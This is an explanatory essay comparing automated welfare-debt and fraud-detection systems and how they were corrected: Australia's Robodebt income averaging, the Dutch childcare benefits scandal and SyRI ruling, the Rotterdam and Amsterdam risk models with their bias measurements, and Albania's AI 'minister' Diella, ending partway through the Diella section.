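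In an invented case, Mia earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws a benefit for the other 13, when she earns nothing. She reports all of this correctly and owes nothing. The benefit rules let her earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and take away 50 cents for each dollar above that. Her pay for the year is A$15,600, which averages A$600 over 26 fortnights, so the department treats her as having earned A$600 a fortnight while on benefit. On that basis, each payment should have been 0.5 × (600 − 100) = A$250 lower. The department claims 13 × A$250 = A$3,250, plus a 10% penalty of A$325.

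For anyone who reports honestly and earns nothing while on benefit, the false debt before the penalty is:

false debt = fortnights on benefit × 0.5 × (yearly pay ÷ 26 − 100)

If the averaged pay is below A$100, the debt is zero. The table applies the formula to people who earn Mia's wage for different parts of the year.

| Fortnights worked | Yearly pay (A$) | Averaged pay per fortnight (A$) | False debt (A$) |
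|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400 | 92 | 0 |
| 6 | 7,200 | 277 | 1,769 |
| 13 | 15,600 | 600 | 3,250 |
| 20 | 24,000 | 923 | 2,469 |
| 26 | 31,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

Averaging does no harm to people with steady jobs and the most harm to people who work about half the year, such as seasonal workers, who are also likely to need a benefit between jobs. If Mia's employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, the system would have averaged her pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to report the tax year, so her debt depended on how carefully her employer's payroll office filled in the form.

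The method could also miss real overpayments. A man who draws a benefit all year and hides one fortnight's pay of A$1,200 owes A$550 under the same rules. Averaged over the year, that pay is A$46 a fortnight, below the free allowance, so the department claims nothing.

The department knew about the inaccuracy before the scheme began. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts that officers had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences as well as large ones.

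Recipients often had little chance of disproving a debt. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. It also sent letters to addresses people had left years before. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect most debts to be calculated from averages. By late January 2017 it had raised debts calculated this way against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

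### Five years of warnings

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, approved further work on the proposal, including the change in the law that officials said it would need. A few weeks later the proposal went to Cabinet with no mention of averaging and a false assurance that income would be assessed in the same way as before. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

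The online system launched fully in September 2016, and the department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Its staff used to review that many files in a year. By January 2017 the press and social media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had already written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. Colleen Taylor, who worked in the department, tried to raise concerns internally in 2017. Holmes thinks the government should have abandoned the scheme or drastically changed it at this point. Instead, ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the system had not changed.

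The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also looked into the scheme. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials dismissed the 2014 warning with an explanation that Holmes found untrue. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers then cited his report in reply to critics.

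More warnings arrived that July. A senior tax official, Tyson Fawcett, asked for an urgent assurance about how the department was using the tax office's data, and told it to stop using the data until he received it. The barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and the department's general counsel passed a summary to its head, Kathryn Campbell, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

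Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews official decisions. In 431 cases going back to 2016, its members were not satisfied that the averaged debts were accurate. In another 114 they accepted averaging in the circumstances, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. The department followed the tribunal's orders in each case but kept using averages for everyone else. It chose not to ask a higher level of the tribunal to settle the legal question. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level rulings, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear of them. Terry Carney, one of the members who ruled against the department, accuses the government of "gaming" the review system in the University of Sydney's *Professor Emeritus Terry Carney unpacks the Robodebt scheme* (2023).

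In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

The scheme ended after two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that provides lawyers to people who can't afford them. In March the government's own solicitors advised that Masterton's averaged income could not establish a debt. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, also concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis. It settled Amato's case soon afterwards and accepted a court declaration that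 averaged income alone could not establish her debt.

The correction time was about four and a half years from the 2015 pilots, roughly twice as long as in China's famine, though the harm was far smaller. For the last two years and ten months of that period, newspaper readers could have known what was wrong.

### Refunds, compensation and blame

In May 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected on averaged debts and to cancel what people still owed. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, it refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, a total that probably includes the refunds. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* says the government "recovered" A$1.76 billion, but this seems to be the amount it claimed, since the refunds came to less than half of that. The Prime Minister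 of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, presumably including people who never paid.

The scheme also lost money. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on it and collected A$785 million, but after the refunds it was about A$570 million worse off than if it had done nothing, not counting any compensation.

In November 2020 the government settled a class action that victims had begun a year earlier. Besides refunds and cancelled debts, the settlement provided A$112 million, which The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* describes as interest. That is an average of A$280 for each of 400,000 people. The victims reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World puts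 the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. It also reports the commission's finding that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

Establishing who was to blame took much longer. Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. In June 2024 the agency announced it would not investigate them. The agency's inspector then found that the agency's head had committed "officer misconduct" by failing to withdraw fully from that decision, as The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell at the first* recounts. After an independent review, the agency began an investigation in April 2025.

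The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It referred nobody for prosecution because a criminal court could not hear some of the key admissions, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. The Australian Public Service Commission fined or demoted several officials in a separate inquiry that ended in 2024.

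### Why the 2019 election did not stop it

Australia held two general elections while the scheme ran. The first, on 2 July 2016, came before the online system's full launch, when few voters could have heard of the plan. By the second, on 18 May 2019, the press had been reporting on incorrect debts for more than two years. Morrison was prime minister by then, and his coalition won the election.

Even 500,000 victims were only about 3% of the 16.4 million people on the electoral roll. After preferences, the coalition led Labor by about 436,000 votes nationally. About 218,000 coalition voters would have had to switch to Labor to reverse that lead. That is over 40% of the number of victims, many of whom presumably voted Labor already. Seats decide Australian elections, so fewer switches in close seats might have been enough, but the victims lived all over the country.

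Other voters may have approved of the scheme. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop", and Holmes notes that politicians on both sides had long encouraged resentment of people on benefits, although she found very little fraud. If a majority wants the government to be hard on a minority, an election can make the harm last longer. More information might not change this unless people learned that most of the accused had done nothing wrong.

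Voters who disliked the scheme had trouble deciding whom to blame, because two departments shared responsibility for it and several ministers had held the relevant posts. The government said it was using the same method as its predecessors. This was partly true, since staff had matched the same records for years and had sometimes averaged income with the recipient's agreement. The government could also point to the Ombudsman's report.

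An election also combines many questions in one vote. Suppose five voters care equally about three issues, and each votes for the side she prefers on most of them.

| Voter | Welfare debts | Taxes | Hospitals | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Opposition | Government | Government | Government |
| Ben | Government | Opposition | Government | Government |
| Cleo | Government | Government | Opposition | Government |
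| Dev | Opposition | Opposition | Opposition | Opposition |
| Ella | Opposition | Opposition | Opposition | Opposition |
| Majority | Opposition, 3–2 | Opposition, 3–2 | Opposition, 3–2 | Government, 3–2 |

The government wins even though a majority prefers the opposition on each issue. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real elections rarely fit this pattern exactly, but the example shows that a government can survive an unpopular policy even if every voter understands it and votes sensibly.

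### Do voters punish what they learn?

*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, gives good evidence that voters can punish wrongdoing. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. It published the results and sent them to the media. Ferraz and Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in October 2004. Auditors reported on 205 of them before the election and on the other 168 afterwards. Since the lottery decided the order, the two groups should have had similar mayors.

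The researchers compared mayors with the same number of corruption violations. When auditors had found two violations, publishing them before the vote lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or 17%. The effect was larger, about 11 points, where a local radio station could broadcast the news. Mayors with clean audits benefited from radio. Averaged over all mayors, the effect was small and statistically unclear.

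These voters evidently used the information, though most mayors with two violations who would otherwise have won still did. Thad Dunning and colleagues later coordinated seven field experiments in six countries, in which researchers gave voters information about their politicians before an election. But *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019) reports no overall effect on how people voted. Leaflets from researchers may influence voters less than an official audit reported on the radio.

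Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are much more pessimistic about voters. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or social group, and that the rest often reward or punish governments for things no government controls. Their best-known example is the shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points of the vote in the beach counties that November as a result. They also find that voters judge the economy mostly by the months just before an election. If they are right, a government can do harm early in its term without losing votes for it, and even well-informed voters judge governments poorly.

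Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks throughout American history in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018) and found no consistent effect on presidential votes. They also showed that the New Jersey result depends heavily on which places the analysis includes. Achen and Bartels rejected the criticism. Other critics accept that voters punish leaders for disasters but deny that this is foolish, because a flood shows voters how well officials had prepared. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, for example, found in *Make It Rain?* (2011) that American voters punish leaders somewhat for bad weather but respond far more to whether those leaders sought or granted disaster aid.

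These replies counter the claim that voters punish leaders at random. They are less relevant to Robodebt, where most voters saw no damage. The Brazilian audits worked under unusually good conditions. An independent auditor counted the violations, one mayor was responsible for them, and the results came out before the vote. The nearest Australian equivalent was the Ombudsman's 2017 report, but a senior official had misled the Ombudsman. Australians who trusted the report would have concluded that the debts were accurate.

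Even in Brazil, voters may not have been the main deterrent. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Ferraz, Finan and Eric Avis found that auditing a municipality reduced later corruption there by 8% and raised the chance of legal action by 20%. They attribute most of the reduction to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

### What stopped the scheme

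Journalists were the first to notice the error, and they explained it within four months of the online launch, much as Sen would expect of a free press. But the government did not fear the coverage enough to change course, and the press had no power to order the department to stop.

The tribunal could cancel a debt but not the rule behind it. Its 431 rulings amount to about one for every 900 people who later got a refund. Such an appeal system can help a bad rule survive, because it satisfies the people most determined to fight and leaves everyone else's debts in place.

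One person with a wrong debt and a lawyer could challenge the whole method in the Federal Court. Victoria Legal Aid announced such a challenge in February 2019, and the government retreated about nine months later. Most of the delay in correcting the scheme therefore came before anyone got the question to a court that could settle it. The average refund was just under A$2,000, far less than a Federal Court case costs, so few people could sensibly have sued on their own. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) accordingly asked the government to consider this role when deciding legal aid funding. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings, and that the department bring them to its senior officials' attention.

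Courts protect a minority only as far as the law does. Parliament could have passed an act allowing averaging, and Amato would then have had a much weaker case. Holmes thought such a bill would have met strong opposition, which may be why officials preferred to avoid one. If she is right, having to ask Parliament openly would have been a safeguard, and the misleading Cabinet submission removed it.

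The royal commission came too late to stop the scheme, but it established what had happened and uncovered evidence that supported the larger compensation. It was held because Labor had promised it before winning the May 2022 election, so voters helped repair the harm even though they had not ended the scheme. An unelected government could have held an inquiry, but it would have had less reason to let a judge question its own former ministers in public.

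The commission made 57 recommendations. The ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek count 56 in their *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, all accepted at least in principle. Their count leaves out the last one, a call to repeal the section of the Freedom of Information Act that keeps Cabinet papers secret.

### From averages to AI

A clerk could have done Robodebt's central calculation by hand, and in 2015 staff ran a manual version that also relied on averages. Computers made it practical to apply the calculation to 866,857 suspected overpayments from the first three tax years alone, without an officer who might have called Mia to ask when she had worked. They also made the errors almost perfectly correlated, because everybody with the same pattern of work got the same false result.

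Because averaging was simple, Carney or Hanks could explain in a paragraph why it didn't prove a debt, and a judge could follow them without a technical expert. The commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms it uses in automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publishing Robodebt's rules would have exposed averaging immediately. Publishing a machine-learning model with billions of numerical settings would reveal much less, because nobody can tell from those settings why the model flagged a particular person. To show that it made systematic mistakes, critics would need many of its decisions and the true facts of each case.

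An AI system might well have been more accurate, since it could have read payslips, phoned people to ask when they had worked, and noticed that Mia's pay stopped when her benefit began. But if it had been right in 95% of those 866,857 cases, it would still have been wrong about 43,000 times. If most of these mistakes were false accusations, the victims would have been harder to find than Robodebt's, because they might have had no pattern of work in common. They would also have had more trouble persuading anyone, because officials could point out that the system was nearly always right.

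The legal principle from Amato's case applies to such a system too. A model's estimate that someone probably owes money doesn't establish that she does, or how much. The department could use the estimate to choose which files an officer should check, as it had used data matching before 2015. If it instead sends a bill and treats silence as agreement, people who have moved house, fallen ill or stopped opening official letters will have to pay when the model is wrong, however good the model is. In March 2026, more than six years after the government gave up averaging, the independent MP Kate Chaney, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

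## The Netherlands: a national benefits scandal and city fraud algorithms

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and demanded repayments that many could not afford. In the last few of those years, Rotterdam used its own model to find people breaking the welfare rules, and Amsterdam began to design one. We can therefore compare a national system with local ones that had the same courts, press and welfare law.

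### How one missing receipt cost a year's benefit

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance, and the parents pay the rest of the bill. If officials check the claim later, the parents have to prove what they paid.

Suppose a nursery costs €12,000 a year, and the benefit covers 90% of that, or €10,800. The parents can prove they paid €11,900 but have lost a receipt for the other €100. Under a proportional rule, they would repay €90. The tax authority instead held that parents who could not prove the full cost were entitled to nothing, so it would have reclaimed the whole €10,800. When officials suspected intent or gross negligence, they also refused the usual repayment plans.

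From 2013, officials used a risk model to help choose which families to check. The model was trained on earlier applications and scored each new one, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about how the model worked.

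The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the repayment rule determined how much they lost. If officials check 1,000 families and 100 of them have lost a €100 receipt, those 100 families lose a total of €1.08 million under the full-repayment rule and €9,000 under a proportional rule. Choosing the 1,000 families by lottery would have spread the losses more fairly between citizens and migrants but would not have reduced the total. Under such a harsh rule, a more accurate model can do more damage because it finds more families with missing receipts.

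Officials also chose families without the model. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they suspected the Eindhoven childminding agency the families used. False accusations had begun years before the model existed, and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that has investigated several welfare algorithms, says it is unclear how large a role the model played. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, cites the scandal as an example of what algorithms do without safeguards. This is a fair description of the discrimination, but safeguards on the algorithm alone would have left the repayment rule in place.

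The law did not clearly require that rule. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it for years and then abandoned it in October 2019, although parliament had not changed the statute. Officials and judges could have chosen the milder reading much earlier.

### Who exposed it, and who lost office

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. That August the National Ombudsman also criticised the families' treatment. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pursuing their case, and in September 2018 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought it to national attention. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, then spent more than two years pressing ministers for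 documents, even though Omtzigt belonged to one of the governing parties.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and on 15 January 2021 Mark Rutte's government resigned. The resignation did Rutte little harm. An election was already due in March, and he stayed on as caretaker. The pandemic dominated the campaign, his party again won the most seats, and the same four parties formed the next government. But Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister in an earlier government, stepped down as leader of the opposition Labour party. As with Robodebt, an election left the prime minister in office, although this time most of the facts were public.

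Voters later rewarded the critics. Omtzigt founded a party that won 20 of the 150 seats in November 2023, and Palmen entered parliament with it. She has been the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents since December 2024, apart from a short break in 2025.

Estimates of the number of victims have risen as more people came forward. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, puts the number at nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or children of migrants. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for compensation, and the government had accepted roughly 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Many lost a home, a business or a marriage. In 2026 the government is still processing claims for losses above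 that sum.

### A court stops SyRI

A court ruling ended another national system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). It let public bodies link their records on taxes, benefits, housing and debts to find addresses where fraud seemed likely, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

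The organisations could challenge the whole system without first finding a person with a wrong debt who was willing to sue, so such a case is a faster route to correction than an individual appeal, at least where the law allows it. But the ruling covered only one statute. Lighthouse Reports (2024), working with the radio programme Argos, found that officials continued other projects that looked for benefits fraud neighbourhood by neighbourhood, with little or no legal basis. Insiders had warned about these projects for over a decade, but the government did not announce that it would halt them until November 2023, after months of reporting.

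### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From January 2017 a model ranked them by their risk of breaking the rules, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The consulting firm Accenture developed the first version. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse, the model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Its 315 inputs included caseworkers' opinions about people's appearance and how outgoing they were.

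Lighthouse obtained the model and tested it. To isolate the effect of gender, its reporters made two copies of the training data, one in which everybody was a man and one in which everybody was a woman, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. In similar tests, people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch, and an invented migrant mother was over five times as likely as a single Dutch man.

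Higher scores alone don't show that the model was wrong about these groups, because Lighthouse had no data on who in them had broken the rules. The case that it misjudged young people is stronger, because age affected the score more than anything else, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

In the city's own tests, the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had broken some rule, often by mistake. If the city's figure means that the model found 50% more rule-breakers, investigating 1,000 people would identify about 315 instead of 210, and the other 685 would be investigated despite having broken no rule. The city would have to investigate 1,500 people chosen at random to find the same 315. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse,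 called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if this reading of the city's figure is right, but the gain was small for a system that collected so much about people's lives.

In 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's independent auditor, reported that the model's data could lead to biased results and that the city had not checked whether its algorithms were better than the methods they replaced. The city told Lighthouse that its own assessments had also found bias and that it had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias. It suspended the model in mid-2021 and selected people at random while it worked on a new version. The city abandoned that version because it could not rule out bias linked to origin, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms.

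Rotterdam also softened its rules, for instance by letting people accept more money from relatives. Penalties fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021, though the pandemic may account for part of the fall. As in the childcare scandal, the harm depended on what happened to people after the model selected them.

### Amsterdam consults, tests and stops

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to decide, in place of a caseworker, which welfare applications to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit them at home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

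The designers avoided the most obvious dangers. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its model showed how much each input added to the score. An official had to check every application it flagged, and two more officials took part before anybody lost a benefit, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

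The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, and they approved the plan. It also presented the plan to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the project, arguing that the method was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* uses Smart Check as its example and describes a survey of benefit recipients. Even a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly, which suggests that de Koning may be right.

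To test the model for bias, the city had to decide what bias meant. Lighthouse used the city's data to calculate four measures of bias for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

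Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures and Dutch applicants on the other. When errors are more common in one group, no model can equalise all four measures unless it is almost perfectly accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 people in group A have errors in their applications, and 20 of 100 in group B. In each group, the model finds three quarters of the errors, and a quarter of the people it flags are innocent. It then flags 40 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, 5 of them wrongly. The city would therefore investigate 10 of the 60 innocent people in group A (17%) and 5 of the 80 in group B (6%). To equalise those rates, it would have to miss more errors in group A or investigate more innocent people in group B.

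Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged in each group, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally. The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The results showed bias against migrants, so the data scientists gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. The gap between migrants and other applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and others grew.

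The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The table shows which group was more likely to have an application wrongly flagged.

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
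| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The corrected model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at finding real errors. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. The new bias was harder to explain. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had stopped the pilot. The project had cost about €535,000.

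Even this careful pilot may have been too small to measure bias well. If the model wrongly flagged 80 people, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 44 women and 36 men. Eighty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about four times in ten. De Koning wanted another twelve months of testing. A longer pilot would have given a clearer answer but also sent more innocent people to investigators.

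### Why Amsterdam stopped sooner

| System | People reached | Correction time | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefit checks | About 40,000 recognised victims | About 14 years for the repayment rule, 6 or 7 for the risk model | The Council of State ended the rule; the government withdrew the model |
| SyRI | Residents of selected neighbourhoods | At most 6 years | A court, after organisations sued |
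| Rotterdam's model | About 30,000 scored, about 1,000 investigated a year | About 4.5 years | The city, after its Court of Audit reported |
| Smart Check | Nearly 1,600 applicants | Under 6 months | The responsible member of the city executive |

The local systems took less time to correct, but being local can't explain the difference between the two cities. Rotterdam has its own elected council and about as many welfare recipients as Amsterdam, yet its model ran about as long as Robodebt. Amsterdam itself had previously used the Fraud Scorecard, a cruder system from the early 2000s that treated gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

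Amsterdam's voters and their representatives did not stop Smart Check either. Council members first heard about it in March 2023, the month the pilot was supposed to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Greens, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. The people most affected had objected a year earlier, but the city overruled them.

The pilot made more difference. It had an end date, so somebody had to decide to continue, while Rotterdam's model would have kept running until somebody decided to stop it. The pilot also revealed a fault that tests on old applications had missed. But a pilot helps only if the people in charge will accept a bad result, and Australia had tried Robodebt on a small scale before extending it nationwide.

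The national scandal probably made Amsterdam's officials willing to accept one. Trouw reported that the city designed its model to avoid the earlier disasters. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Sen thought that fear of criticism would make governments prevent famines. The same fear seems to have influenced Amsterdam's officials, though only after the childcare scandal had shown politicians the consequences of such a failure. Rotterdam, too, suspended its model within months of the government's resignation.

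We can't tell from one pilot in one city how much each cause contributed. But a national government could also try a system in one town first, with an end date and a published standard for success, so Amsterdam's main advantage over Rotterdam isn't exclusive to local government.

### Are algorithms easier to audit than officials?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own measurements, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision.

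In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to find. An official who treats women unfairly may hide the reasons or not know them. An auditor can inspect an algorithm's data and objective, change one fact about a person and see whether the score changes. Correcting one model may also be simpler than retraining thousands of officials. They say this depends on laws that require governments and firms to keep the necessary records and let others examine them.

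The Dutch systems support the argument about inspection. Lighthouse's test with two copies of the same people is the kind of audit described in that argument, and nobody could run it on a caseworker. Amsterdam measured the bias of its caseworkers only because it was building a model to replace them. The case of a Rotterdam man who uses the name Oran shows how hard human choices can be to examine. The city accused him of fraud in 2018 over a loan from a relative, and he took until June 2021 to clear his name. When he obtained his file, he learned that the algorithm had not selected him and that officials had decided to investigate single men.

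But somebody has to carry out the audit. Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to test for bias against particular groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Lighthouse needed nearly two years to get its material. Of the dozens of cities it asked, only Rotterdam gave it full access, including some training data that the city released by accident. By then, the city was no longer using the model. Secrecy at the tax authority prevented outsiders from auditing its risk model at all.

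Public registers are a poor substitute for access to the model. According to Rotterdam's entry, its algorithm did not process age, but age was its most important input. A pilot of Amsterdam's Smart Check found neither fairer treatment nor better detection, but the city's entry, last changed two years later in September 2025, still lists both as advantages.

It is easier to change a model than to get the intended result. Amsterdam removed one bias by adjusting the training data, but the opposite bias appeared in live use. Even a perfect audit would not settle which differences between groups are acceptable. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far statistical tests match the legal test for discrimination. IJmker thinks elected politicians should decide what counts as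 bias and when profiling is justified.

A comparison with officials also has to account for correlated error, because a model applies the same bias to every file. This makes the bias easier to find in an audit, but until someone carries out that audit, it harms more people than one caseworker's prejudice would.

Amsterdam is still open to using software. In a letter to the city's Court of Audit in October 2023, a few weeks before the pilot ended, the city executive said that a complete ban on algorithms was neither possible nor desirable. It gave the cars that scan for unpaid parking as an example of a useful algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

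Amsterdam requires a second person to check each decision a caseworker makes on an application. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council, describes a plan the city drafted in 2024 to add random checks to those prompted by an official's suspicion. If the random checks find errors about as often as the others do, officials' suspicions are no better than random selection at finding errors.

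## Albania's AI minister for public contracts

In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister, promising that it would make public contracts free of corruption. A year later, officials had only just drafted the technical specifications for the software that was supposed to do this. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its fraud model on real applications before its politicians decided whether to keep it.

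### From online assistant to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for official documents. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions and digitally sealed 36,000 documents, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who told the German broadcaster DW that her contract covered one year's use on the portal and that nobody had told her the avatar would be used for a minister.

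Rama and his government described the new job in two incompatible ways. Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for state contracts, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature* (2025) also reported Rama as saying that the AI would get all decisions on tenders. But El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. The first version is central algorithmic control, with one system choosing the winner for every ministry, while the second is decision support.

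In practice Diella was doing neither. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), a group of investigative newsrooms, found in September 2026 that its role was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that the team had barely finished writing the specifications. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in Uruguay's El País, summarises these findings and adds that Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

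The assistant on the portal has meanwhile improved. People can now describe what they need in ordinary language, and the software finds the service and helps prepare the document. The government claims more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents since the launch, and about 20,000 interactions a day for the latest version. These figures come from a video in which the avatar presents a plan to centralise public purchasing, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The video still describes Diella's work on tenders as a future task. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, says she aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. The announcement is undated but probably from 2026, which would mean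 two years between Diella's appointment as minister and its first work on contracts.

### The investigation of the agency that built it

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs the Albanian state's digital infrastructure. It developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and operates it. In December 2025 SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest.

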